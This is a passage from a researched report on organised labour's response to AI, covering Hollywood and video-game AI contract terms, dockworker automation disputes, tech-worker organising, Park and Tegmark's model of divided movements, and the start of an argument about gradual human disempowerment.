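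Success is harder to define as well. Independence and the right to vote are easy to recognise, and Stephan and Chenoweth could check whether a campaign had achieved its goal within two years. People who want to steer a technology may ask for safer systems, slower deployment or a share of the profits, and they have to defend whatever they win each time the technology changes. Acemoglu and Robinson's argument may carry over better than the success rates, because it concerns any promise made under temporary pressure. A company that promises during a strike to retrain its staff can abandon the plan once they return to work, unless they have secured a contract, a law or a seat on the board that lets them enforce it.

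San Francisco's ban on facial recognition shows how limited a concession over a technology can be. It applied only to the city's own departments, so private companies could go on using the technology. Social Change Lab, writing in Waging Nonviolence, says the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a black man in Detroit whom a facial recognition system had misidentified, gave activists the means to force bans in cities such as San Francisco. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before the arrest.

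The article also cites Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After thousands of employees objected, Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew its contract. The employees had leverage because the company needed their skills and could not easily replace them. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors.

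## Strikes, contracts and workplace organising over AI, 2023 to 2026

About 11,500 US film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America went on strike on 2 May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. They were bargaining with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which negotiates for the big studios and streaming services. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members, called its film and television performers out on strike in July. The writers ended their strike on 27 September, and the actors ended theirs in November, after 118 days by SAG-AFTRA's count. AI was only one cause of the strikes, as both unions also wanted a larger share of streaming income.

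### What the writers and actors won in 2023

The writers' AI clause works mainly by stopping studios from saving money on AI-generated drafts. A rewrite pays less than an original script, so a studio could have generated a first draft with AI and paid a writer the lower rate to revise it. Under the new contract, AI output does not count as literary material. A company that gives a writer an AI draft must disclose that AI generated it and pay the writer as if the draft did not exist.

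*What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces a worked example from the contract. A company that gives Writer A an AI-written screenplay to rewrite owes Writer A at least the full minimum for a screenplay, plus a supplement for working without assigned material. The AI draft cannot reduce Writer A's credit. If the company later hires Writer B to revise Writer A's script, Writer B gets the ordinary minimum for a rewrite, because by then a person has written the script.

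A company cannot require writers to use a program such as ChatGPT to write, but it can require them to use a program that checks for plagiarism. Writers who want to use AI need the company's consent.

The clause does not require a company to hire a writer. Copyright law is a stronger deterrent to filming an unedited AI-written script, because American courts do not protect work without a human author. The clause also leaves open whether studios can train AI systems on writers' scripts, and both sides reserved their legal rights on that question.

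The contract allows a company to tell a writer to work from an AI draft, provided it discloses the source and pays the full fee. Some supporters of the strike overstated the contract's protections. *AI and the Future of Work* (2023), an article in the left-wing economics magazine Dollars & Sense, argued that writers now decided how studios used AI in scripts and that nobody could force them to use AI material.

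The actors were more worried about digital replicas, computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. The studios had wanted to scan background actors for half a day's pay and use the copies for any purpose, according to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*. At the time, the studios' alliance disputed that description of its offer.

Under the 2023 contract, a producer generally needs a performer's consent to use their digital replica in each film and must give a reasonably specific description of how it will be used. The producer cannot hide the request in standard terms. If the replica is used in the film it was made for, the producer must estimate how many days the performer would have worked in person and usually pay for those days, plus any residuals (payments for later showings). SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* also lists exceptions.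 Producers need no consent for routine editing, and in 2023 they could still alter an actor's lips without consent to match dialogue in another language. Background actors also won a rule requiring producers to fill a set number of background roles with people rather than replicas.

The actors had less protection against synthetic performers, AI-generated characters who look human but resemble no identifiable actor. A producer had to notify the union and bargain before using one in a human role, but the union failed to win a veto, TheWrap's *What SAG-AFTRA's Contract Gives — And Doesn't Give — on AI Protection* reported. The union could claim only money damages, and the rule did not cover non-human characters, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence Terms of SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract* (2023). This was the larger gap for the union's future bargaining power,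 because a studio that can invent a face may not need to deal with an actor to get one.

### The video-game strike

Video-game performers worked under a separate contract, which had expired in November 2022 and contained no AI protections (Fortune, 2024). After more than 18 months of talks, they began a strike on 26 July 2024 that lasted almost 11 months. They took far longer than the film actors to get a deal, partly because they could stop less of their employers' work.

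Striking film actors could walk off a half-finished production, but the game performers' old contract had a clause, Side Letter Six, that let them keep working on games that had entered production before a strike. Game Developer explained the clause after players noticed that a character's voice had changed in *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6*, which the strike did not cover. Large games take years to make, so the exemption probably protected many of the titles that companies most wanted to finish.

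Individual refusals were riskier still, because a company can replace an actor and still release the game, even if the new voice may annoy players. Emeri Chase and Nicholas Thurkettle withheld their work from *Zenless Zone Zero* over AI, although the union had not called a strike against that game and Thurkettle was not a member. Both say they learned from the game's update notes that other actors had replaced them, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Zenless Zone Zero voice actors replaced following SAG-AFTRA strike decisions*.

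The union also accused Formosa Interactive, a voice-production company, of moving a struck game to a shell company and advertising for non-union actors. In response, the union called a strike against *League of Legends*, an unrelated game that Formosa worked on, to stop work that the company could not move so easily. Fortune covered the dispute in September 2024.

Other companies accepted the union's AI terms so that they could keep hiring its members. Within the first months of the strike, they had signed agreements covering 80 games, which SAG-AFTRA cited as proof that its terms were affordable. That argument is reasonable for the companies that signed, but the large publishers that held out had more games and characters, and therefore more to gain from cheap replicas.

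The final contract, which 95.04% of voting members approved in July 2025, raised pay by 15.17% immediately and by 3% in each of the next three Novembers, according to Graphic Policy's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve the 2025 Video Game Agreement* (2025). The increases compound to about 26%. Companies must now get written consent for replicas and report how they use them. If a replica generates speech in real time, as a chatbot character does, the performer receives 7.5 times the minimum rate. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike to stop companies from using replicas of their voices, according to Network ISA's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike*.

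The performers won substantial terms despite their weak position. One reason may be that publishers still needed experienced actors for future games and could rely less each month on the exemption for older titles. The AI terms may also have been cheap to concede, since companies pay nothing under them unless they use replicas.

An AI copy of a performer's voice can take work from other actors even when the performer has consented. In May 2025 *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who talked to players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had agreed before his death to this use of his recordings. SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the federal labour board against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of the game's owner, Epic Games. It said the company had neither notified the union nor bargained before replacing actors who used to imitate Jones's Vader in games.

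The charge did not obviously slow Epic's use of AI characters. In April 2026 the company introduced a feature that lets outside creators add AI-powered characters to their own parts of *Fortnite*, according to an update to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*.

### What changed in the 2026 contracts

The Hollywood writers' and actors' contracts came up for renewal in 2026, and both unions settled without a strike. The writers reached agreement in early April, within weeks of starting talks, and ratified it by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the Writers Guild of America's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026). The actors announced a deal on 2 May and approved it in June. Both contracts run for four years instead of the usual three, so the unions will have to wait an extra year to reopen the main terms while AI continues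 to improve.

The writers kept their 2023 protections but added little to them. A company that licenses their scripts to train a commercial AI system must now notify the guild in writing. The guild can ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers, but it has no right to refuse the licence or receive a fixed share. In November 2025 the guild's eastern branch joined a court brief arguing that training AI on copyrighted work without consent is not fair use, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *Artificial Intelligence*.

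Health insurance was a more urgent problem for the writers. Fewer jobs and rising medical costs had strained their health fund, and the companies agreed to contribute a projected $280 million in new money over the contract. In return, writers accepted higher premiums, and the most they might pay for treatment each year rose from $1,000 to $2,500, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*. When fewer members are working, a union has less money for benefits and more reason to use its bargaining power to protect them.

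The actors gained more on AI. Their new terms close several gaps in the 2023 contract:

- A replica made from a film's ordinary footage, without a scan, now gets the same protection as one made from a scan.
- A producer cannot justify an alteration by pointing to a script that the actor had not received by the day of the scene.
- A producer who uses an existing replica must pay at least the daily minimum, where the 2023 contract had set no minimum.
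- From July 2027, film producers must get consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language.

Under another change listed in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers may not use a replica during a strike if they need the actor's consent for that use and the actor could have refused to do the work in person. The rule protects the union's power to bargain over everything else, since a strike would cost studios much less if they could finish films with copies of the strikers. It covers only replicas, so if synthetic performers become good enough, a studio might use them to keep working through a strike, although it would first have to notify the union and bargain.

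SAG-AFTRA had been expected to propose that studios pay into a fund whenever they used a synthetic performer, so that replacing an actor would save them nothing. The idea was known as the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress who caused an uproar in 2025. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reported that studio sources said they would not accept it because their use of synthetics was still hypothetical. The union instead won a promise that producers would not use a synthetic in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value" to the film, including compared with a replica of a real actor. If the two sides disagree, an arbitrator can award more than an actor would have earned.

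The contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks uncertainty will deter producers, who would also have to allow about a month for bargaining and arbitration. This may deter them while synthetics are a novelty. But a producer who could save millions might accept the delay, and other producers would learn how to win from a few rulings against the union.

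There is little evidence yet of how well the 2023 protections worked. They survived the first renewal intact, and the actors' list of fixes suggests that their union had found real loopholes. But if studios had not begun to use synthetic performers, the rules on them can hardly have been seriously tested. The writers' clause set pay but did not guarantee work, and the number of writing jobs fell while it was in force, partly because the industry as a whole was shrinking.

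SAG-AFTRA members approved the 2026 actors' contract by a larger margin than the 2023 one, but on a lower turnout. In 2023, 78.33% voted yes on a turnout of 38.15%, according to the union. In 2026, 91.42% voted yes on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. About 30% of eligible members therefore voted for the 2023 deal and 18% for the 2026 deal. Many of those who didn't vote may have been content to let an expected result go through.

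### The East Coast docks

On 1 October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers in the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas, in their first coast-wide strike since 1977. Contract talks had broken down in June after the union objected that an automated gate at a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was processing lorries without its members. By 3 October the employers had made a much larger pay offer, a rise of about 62% over six years. The union suspended the strike until 15 January to negotiate over automation.

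The two sides reached agreement a week before that deadline, and nearly 99% of voting members approved it in February 2025. The contract runs until 2030 and keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. Employers can introduce some semi-automated equipment if they guarantee jobs alongside it. The eastern union got the pay rise and kept much of its control over new machinery, whereas the West Coast longshoremen had sold their work rules in 1960.

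The dockworkers' employers needed a settlement within days or weeks because a closed port costs far more than its workers' wages. Importers run short of goods, ships queue offshore, and an employer cannot move the harbour to another country. A film studio, by contrast, can wait for months while releasing films it has already finished, and a game publisher can recast a character.

The strike also began at a politically favourable time for the union, five weeks before a presidential election. President Biden could have asked a court to order the strikers back to work for 80 days but declined, and his officials urged the shipping companies to raise their offer. In December the president-elect, Donald Trump, publicly took the union's side on automation. A union whose strike hurt the public just as much, but whose members' support neither party sought, might have faced an injunction.

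The employers argued that they needed modern equipment to move more cargo through ports with little room to expand. If they were right, importers and consumers will pay for some of the jobs the contract protects. The dockworkers' success is only a partial guide to AI disputes, because cranes and gates are expensive and easy to see. A union can spot an automated gate and refuse to work beside it, but it may not notice when an office starts using software for part of somebody's job.

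### Technology workers

The people who build AI systems seem well placed to apply pressure, as Google employees did in 2018 when they opposed Project Maven. About 4,000 signed a letter of protest and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it removed that pledge in February 2025. The pledge was a company policy that Google could change without consulting employees, who by 2025 had less power to object.

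Emily Mazo, who studies technology workers' organising at Columbia University, divides its recent history into waves. From about 2014 to 2019, workers mostly protested about issues beyond their own working conditions, such as immigration policy and government contracts. Many met with retaliation or silence, and from 2019 to 2022 workers turned to pay, dismissals and union drives. She says repeated layoffs since late 2022, and employers' claims that AI can replace programmers, have made the present wave more precarious. Mazo spoke to Bansal (2026) for the Tech Policy Press article *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, which puts technology layoffs since the start of 2025 at close to 400,000.

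Meta's employees began their campaign after the company decided to record how they used their computers, including mouse movements and keystrokes, to train AI models. In May 2026 they put up flyers against the programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, in at least five American offices. More than 1,600 employees, roughly 2% of staff, signed a petition. That month Meta also cut around 10% of its workforce. In June it said employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

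This was a small concession, because the programme continued and employees could keep only short periods of work out of it. Some employees in London have been recruiting for United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of the Communication Workers Union. One organiser told Bansal that colleagues used to see high pay as fair compensation for the risk of a layoff, but that monitoring and forced transfers to AI work had changed their minds.

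Google DeepMind staff in Britain voted in May 2026 to unionise, chiefly to oppose the company's supply of AI to the military. The vote alone does not oblige Google to negotiate. If Google refuses to recognise a union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a state body that can order recognition if enough workers support it. Even then, the law would require Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. To win a say over military contracts, staff would need Google's agreement or a credible threat to leave or stop work. Such a threat may be credible, because experienced AI researchers are hard to replace.

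Oracle's laid-off employees had almost no leverage. In April 2026 more than 600 of them signed a letter asking for higher severance pay and longer health coverage. They said Oracle had used them to train AI systems before dismissing them. According to the organisers, the company replied that it would accept only individual letters, and those didn't succeed either. Oracle did not respond to Bansal's request for comment.

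Unlike Commonwealth Bank's call-centre staff, Oracle's former employees had no union to take up their case. They lived in several countries and had to find one another through an online chat group. They could not strike because they no longer worked for Oracle, and the company refused to deal with them as a group, insisting on individual letters.

Kaitlin Cort, who helped them organise, has founded a group called What We Will for technology workers affected by AI. Most of the people who now approach her want a union, which was not true before. She could connect workers at different companies, but so far their demands have little in common. Former Oracle staff wanted money, Meta staff want less surveillance, and DeepMind staff object to a certain type of customer.

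The Alphabet Workers Union, formed at Google's parent company in 2021, is starting with job security. It wants voluntary exit packages before compulsory layoffs, an end to quotas for performance ratings, and protection for workers on visas. Dan Freedman, a member and software engineer, told Bansal that conversations about organising had doubled in a year and that colleagues no longer had many other jobs to go to.

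### A divided labour movement

Unions disagree about whether to work with AI companies, bargain over how employers use the technology or try to stop it. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, partnered with Microsoft in December 2023. Microsoft promised to listen to workers about AI and agreed to a framework for staying neutral when workers organise. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million training academy with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

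Partnership with an AI company gives a union early information and a chance to influence products before employers buy them. For a federation whose members mostly do not work for AI companies, it may be the only direct access to those companies. But a union that depends on a company's money for training may find it harder to oppose that company later, and the company does not have to change a product after consulting the union.

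Building unions have a more immediate interest, since their members wire, plumb and erect data centres. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026), an article in the left-wing publication Truthout, quotes a Politico headline about their position: "Voters fear AI. Unions want the jobs". An electricians' union can reasonably argue that if it refused the work, non-union contractors would take it and the data centre would open anyway. The jobs are also certain and well paid, while the harm to clerks or translators is disputed and falls on other unions' members or on people with no union.

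Other unions want data centre construction to stop, at least for now. National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants support a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. The bill would halt new data centres until the federal government had put safeguards in place. Arria reports that some union leaders who have embraced AI face opposition from their own members.

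This makes it harder for labour to use its strongest leverage over AI companies, which is refusing to build data centres. A refusal by construction workers could delay AI systems that threaten many occupations at once, but those workers would lose work while most of the benefit went to other people. This is a free-rider problem among unions. Members in threatened jobs could in principle compensate the construction workers, but no union has enough money to do that on the scale of the data-centre boom.

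Most workers have no union to represent them in disputes over AI. In 2024, 9.9% of American employees belonged to a union, and only 5.9% of those in the private sector, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hollywood and the docks are exceptional because their unions cover most of the experienced workforce. Clerks, programmers and customer-service staff in private companies seldom have a union contract that could include an AI clause. In Britain, about 22% of workers belong to a union, but membership is lower in private companies than in public services.

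Economists have a further objection to relying on contracts, even where unions are strong. In the 1980s Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower argued that employees with secure jobs, whom they called insiders, can use the cost of replacing them to bargain for terms that discourage firms from hiring anyone else. An AI clause could have the same effect. If it makes existing staff expensive to replace but leaves the company free not to fill vacancies, the company can cut its workforce by waiting for people to leave.

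The writers' 2026 contract offers some support for this view. From July 2027 a writer must earn $53,773 a year to qualify for health coverage, up from $46,759 in 2025. Writers will also need to earn $200,000 in a year to add credits towards coverage between jobs. They now receive the first credit when they qualify for the plan. Established writers can meet these requirements more easily than beginners. The guild says the changes were necessary to keep the fund solvent, and the alternative might have been worse coverage for everyone.

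The criticism is less fair when applied to the AI terms. The writers' minimum rates apply to anyone a studio hires for a covered script, including someone who has never sold one. An actor on a first job has the same right to refuse a replica as an established performer. These terms protect newcomers once they are hired, but don't require studios to hire them.

Minimum staffing rules do more for future entrants because they preserve positions that someone else can fill when the present holder leaves. Examples are the actors' reserved background roles and the dockworkers' guarantee of jobs alongside new equipment. Employers resist such rules because they limit the savings from automation, and customers may pay for work that a machine could do more cheaply. Few unions can win these rules, and the young people who have fared worst in the American payroll data are mainly looking for work in offices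 without unions.

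## A 2023 model of why people threatened by AI fail to unite

People who are losing work to AI get little practical help from people who may lose it later. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) tries to explain why with a mathematical model of conflict. Park and Tegmark were both physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tegmark also founded and chairs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that had called that year for a pause in training the most advanced AI systems.

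Park and Tegmark use digital artists as their main example. They compare images that the AI program Midjourney produced in July 2022 with much better ones from July 2023. During that year, some artists wanted to oppose AI art immediately, while others thought people were exaggerating the threat. In December 2022, an artist who posted as DM Hemlock described feeling torn because respected colleagues were on both sides. A month later, another artist admitted having wrongly believed that art was almost impossible to automate. Park and Tegmark conclude that artists who waited probably missed opportunities.

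A few social media posts can show that artists disagreed, but not that the disagreement hurt them. Artists who did act had won little by late 2023. Sarah Andersen and others had sued Midjourney, Stability AI and DeviantArt for copyright infringement, and the judge had said he was inclined to dismiss most of their complaint, though they could file it again. Freelance illustrators had no common employer to strike against, so they might have had little leverage even if they had all agreed. Park and Tegmark credit the Hollywood writers' success partly to their decision to act early, but the writers also had a union that could stop production.

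### A chain of battles

Park and Tegmark call the two sides the "pro-human movement" and the "AI replacement movement", names that favour the first. In more neutral terms, the first side wants to limit AI to uses that assist people instead of replacing them, and the second wants to prevent such limits.

The movement has m parts and the opponent has n. Illustrators might be one part of the movement and lawyers another. The two sides fight one battle at a time, each between one part of the movement and one part of the opponent. The movement wins once it has won n more battles than it has lost, and it loses once it has lost m more than it has won. Mathematicians call this process gambler's ruin, because it resembles a series of one-coin bets that continues until one player has no coins left.

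The opponent's total strength is s times the movement's. Strength includes money, people, public support and morale, and each side divides it equally among its parts. The movement's chance of winning a battle equals its part's share of the combined strength of the two parts fighting:

p = 1/(1 + x), where x = sm/n.

Here x is the strength of one of the opponent's parts divided by the strength of one of the movement's. The movement's chance of winning the whole conflict is

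q = (1 − x^m)/(1 − x^(m+n)), or m/(m + n) when x = 1.

If the opponent has ten parts and is four times as strong as the movement overall, each part is 0.4 times as strong as a united movement. The united movement wins 71% of battles and has a 60% chance of winning the conflict. If it splits into two equal parts, it wins 56% of battles and its chance of winning the conflict falls to 39%. With three parts, that chance is about 8%.

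Unity is not always best. Against an opponent only twice as strong, a united movement has an 80% chance and a movement in two parts has 84%. A movement in two parts is weaker in each battle, but it can lose the first one and continue, which a united movement cannot. With ten opposing parts, one part does better than two only if s is above about 2.5. Park and Tegmark prove more generally that against a strong enough opponent, complete unity gives the best chance and every further division lowers it.

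They assume that AI's backers are strong enough for this result to apply, citing the industry's funding and the steady improvement of its models. But nobody can measure s, and the result also depends heavily on how many parts the opponent has. Against an opponent four times as strong, a united movement has a 60% chance if the opponent has ten parts, 27% if it has five and 20% if it has one. AI companies compete for customers but may lobby together, so it is unclear how many parts to count.

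Park and Tegmark also allow for luck and for an advantage to the side defending its own territory. Luck can harm a united movement because the movement needs to avoid an early defeat. Replacing x in the example with its square root brings each battle closer to a coin toss and lowers the united movement's chance of success from 60% to 37%.

### The choice to unite

The rest of the model concerns whether members agree to merge m₀ parts into a smaller number, m₁. Each member pays a one-off cost c if the merger goes ahead. If the movement later wins, each receives a benefit b in every future period. Members value a benefit less the longer they have to wait for it, at a discount rate r, so victory is worth b/(e^r − 1) to them today. A member agrees to merge if

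(b/c) × (q(m₁) − q(m₀))/(e^r − 1) ≥ 1.

In other words, the increase in the chance of victory, multiplied by the value of victory, must at least equal the cost.

Park and Tegmark describe the activist Alex Champandard, who in 2023 appealed publicly for a lawyer to help artists, having found few lawyers on their side. Park and Tegmark suggest more lawyers might help if they realised AI also threatened their own jobs. Suppose helping would cost a lawyer $1,000, and victory would be worth $1,000 a year to her. If the opponent is four times as strong, merging two parts into one raises the chance of victory by 21 percentage points.

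At a discount rate of 0.05 a year, victory is worth about $19,500 to the lawyer today. The better chance of victory if she joins is worth about $4,200, so she joins. At a rate of 0.3, victory is worth only about $2,900 and the better chance about $610, so she refuses. The cut-off is a rate of about 0.19, at which a dollar next year is worth 82 cents today.

This cut-off is probably too high. In the formula, the benefits begin in the next period, but a united movement needs at least ten battles to defeat ten parts. If each battle took a year and the benefits began only after the last one, the cut-off would fall to about 0.09.

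### Five reasons to hold back

Park and Tegmark use the formula to define five weaknesses that could keep a member from uniting with others. The lawyer with a discount rate of 0.3 shows myopia, because she cares too little about her future income to pay a cost now. Naivety means underestimating the harm AI will do relative to the cost of helping. For example, if the lawyer thought victory was worth just $200 a year, she would join only if her discount rate was below about 0.04.

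Collaborationism is the belief that one will gain if the opponent wins. The benefit b is then negative, so the member refuses to unite even if uniting costs nothing. Some people may be right to expect a gain, even though the word suggests betrayal. An electrician who builds data centres, for example, has a direct interest in AI's expansion.

The other two weaknesses, defeatism and complacency, come from misjudging the opponent's strength. With ten opposing parts, the gain from merging two parts changes as follows.

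| Opponent's perceived strength (s) | Chance if united | Chance in two parts | Change from uniting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 96% | −6 |
| 2 | 80% | 84% | −4 |
| 4 | 60% | 39% | +21 |
| 6 | 40% | 6% | +35 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.1% | +9 |
| 20 | 0.05% | almost 0 | +0.05 |

A defeatist believes the opponent is so strong that uniting would make almost no difference. If the lawyer with a discount rate of 0.05 thought s was 20, the better chance from uniting would be worth about $10 to her. A complacent member thinks the movement will win without uniting. The label is odd, though, because it also covers someone who thinks the opponent is twice as strong as the movement. That person would refuse to unite because the model gives a movement split in two a better chance than a united one.

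Park and Tegmark collected remarks by people in the AI industry that might encourage each weakness. For complacency they quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng: "Worrying about AI today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." They accept that such remarks do not prove anyone intended to divide the movement. Many may have been sincere forecasts, and a mistaken forecast can discourage people from organising even if it is not part of a campaign.

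### What the model leaves out

Any member can veto the merger, so nobody can benefit from unity without contributing, which removes the ordinary free-rider problem. Each member's agreement is worth the full 21 points, however many members there are, whereas in Olson's large groups one more helper makes almost no difference. The five weaknesses are therefore reasons why people might refuse to help even if free-riding were impossible.

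Requiring unanimity also makes unity fragile. If each of 100 members independently has a 99% chance of agreeing, there is only a 37% chance that all of them will. Most movements don't require unanimity. Hollywood's writers, for example, needed only a majority to ratify their contract. When every member has a veto, they may all refuse to merge even if all would gain, because a member who expects somebody else to use the veto loses nothing by using it too. Threshold models are better suited to this problem because they describe how people respond to what others do.

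In the model, the movement's total strength doesn't depend on how many people join, and merging two parts only combines strength the movement already had. Yet Park and Tegmark set out to explain why people who may later lose work contribute so little. If new recruits doubled the movement's strength, s would fall from 4 to 2 and a united movement's chance would rise from 60% to 80%, almost as large a gain as from merging two parts.

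A larger movement can also be harder to coordinate. Researchers have studied groups of people who try to influence an algorithm's results by jointly changing the data they supply to it. *Sync or Sink* (2025) reports that a group twice as large but with four times as much coordination error could do worse than the smaller group. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), groups with different aims sometimes cancelled out each other's efforts. These experiments concern data, where mistakes are easier to measure than in a strike or a political campaign.

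Despite the paper's title, the opponent makes no decisions in the model. It cannot buy off one part of the movement, delay a product or merge its own parts. The model shows that a strong opponent would benefit from a divided movement, but it does not predict when the opponent would try to divide one or whether it would succeed.

Park and Tegmark support their model with examples from history. In his Italian campaign of 1796–97, Napoleon defeated 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrian troops with 38,000 men by separating the two armies. Packaging companies and their associates, including Coca-Cola, founded the anti-litter group Keep America Beautiful. Park and Tegmark think its advertisements divided environmentalists who wanted to clean up rubbish from those who wanted companies to produce less of it. Both examples show how division might help an opponent, but Park and Tegmark chose them because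 they fit. A proper test would also include divided movements that won, united ones that lost, and evidence of why people refused to unite, which a list of battles does not provide.

The model also keeps s constant, although AI's backers may grow stronger as AI improves. A movement split in two has no reason to unite when s is 2, because it already has an 84% chance of winning. If s rises to 4 before the conflict begins, that chance falls to 39%, and uniting raises it only to 60%. Members who judged their position correctly at the start could therefore still regret waiting.

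### Evidence on how threatened people feel

No published study appears to have tested the model as a whole, but surveys offer some evidence about naivety. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* found that only 3% of respondents in trade, manufacturing and transportation worried about their own jobs, although 65% expected layoffs or fewer jobs in their industry. In education the figures were 2% and 30%. The gap suggests naivety, but both beliefs could be accurate if employers cut jobs mainly by hiring fewer people.

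In a poll covered by Fortune (2026), 18% of American workers thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. Low-paid workers seem more worried. In a poll reported in Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026), 49% of those earning under $50,000 a year thought they could lose their jobs to AI, and 70% said they would stop the development of AI that could eliminate many jobs. Part of the difference comes from the wording, because more people will say that something could happen than that it is likely.

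*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) summarises an experiment by Lergetporer and colleagues, who found that workers underestimated how easily machines could do their jobs and changed their training plans when given more information. It also cites Golin and Rauh, who found that such information increased support for redistribution but had little effect on plans to retrain. In *What is Work For?* (2026), British workers who expected AI to hurt jobs in their industry were more likely to think the political and economic system was "rigged".

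All this is compatible with Park and Tegmark's claim that people will do more if they see a threat to themselves. But people give up nothing by saying in a survey that they support redistribution, and the model concerns what they will give up to help others. A worker who learns of a threat may also respond by training for a safer job, which doesn't help those already losing work.

### Present harms and future dangers

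Park and Tegmark treat two divisions as one. The first is between people who have already lost work and those who will lose it later, who may not help them. The second is among researchers and campaigners, who disagree about whether to focus on AI's present harms, such as bias and lost income, or on future dangers, such as human extinction. These divisions differ because a person can care most about future dangers without expecting to lose a job.

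Critics who emphasise present harms have a serious argument for keeping the causes apart. They say that concern about unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from people AI is already harming, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). A 2023 *Nature* editorial took a similar position, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that rules against current harms may also reduce the chance of catastrophe, so the two aims need not conflict.

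Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of catastrophe has this effect on the public. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some people read news headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential risk headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, participants who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result was of borderline statistical significance and a larger experiment did not reproduce it.

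That is good evidence that the public can worry about more than one kind of harm at a time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it does not settle whether those harms compete for money and political attention. A foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between grants, even if the public can worry about both kinds of harm.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly ignore each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers from the two fields, published up to July 2025. They used a language model to classify how each paper dealt with the other field, leaving out 19 whose full text they could not obtain. They judged that 95.4% did not engage with the other field. Only 32 papers were openly confrontational, and 59 tried to connect the two fields. Much of this lack of engagement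 may be harmless, since a paper on bias in hiring software has no particular reason to discuss extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to work together on shared problems but warn that merging the communities could suppress useful differences. Park and Tegmark's model does not include this drawback of uniting.

Campaigners also disagree about how to reach people outside the movement. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for a campaigning foundation, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation and that people worry more about nearer harms, such as losing a job. If so, those who emphasise future dangers may need to talk about present harms to win support.

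Tegmark has since tried to build the kind of unity he recommended in his model. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a joint declaration on AI by unions, religious groups, conservatives and progressives. Its supporters included the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama. The institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), lists demands that include labels on AI systems and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms. The institute was also spending up to $8 million on advertisements in five states. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say its campaigns would slow innovation and help China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*.

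The declaration shows that groups with very different politics can agree on a set of principles, but endorsing it required little sacrifice from them. In the model, members unite only if they are willing to give something up to do so. One signatory, the American Federation of Teachers, had already accepted money from AI companies for its training academy.

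## The 2025 argument that people will lose the power to resist

Park and Tegmark assumed that a movement against AI would keep the same strength throughout the conflict. Kulveit and colleagues argued in January 2025 that this strength could drain away, until people still had the right to vote, strike and protest but could no longer make anyone give way. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

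1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Some institutions already reward conduct that harms people, and AI systems may follow those rewards more effectively than humans do.
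5. A loss of influence over the economy, culture or the state makes losses in the other two more likely.
6. Conclusion: people could end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, perhaps permanently.

In this argument, people lose the power to resist through ordinary incentives, without a hostile machine or a conspiracy. A firm that replaces its staff with AI saves money, a ministry that automates its casework makes decisions faster, and either may fall behind its rivals if it refuses.

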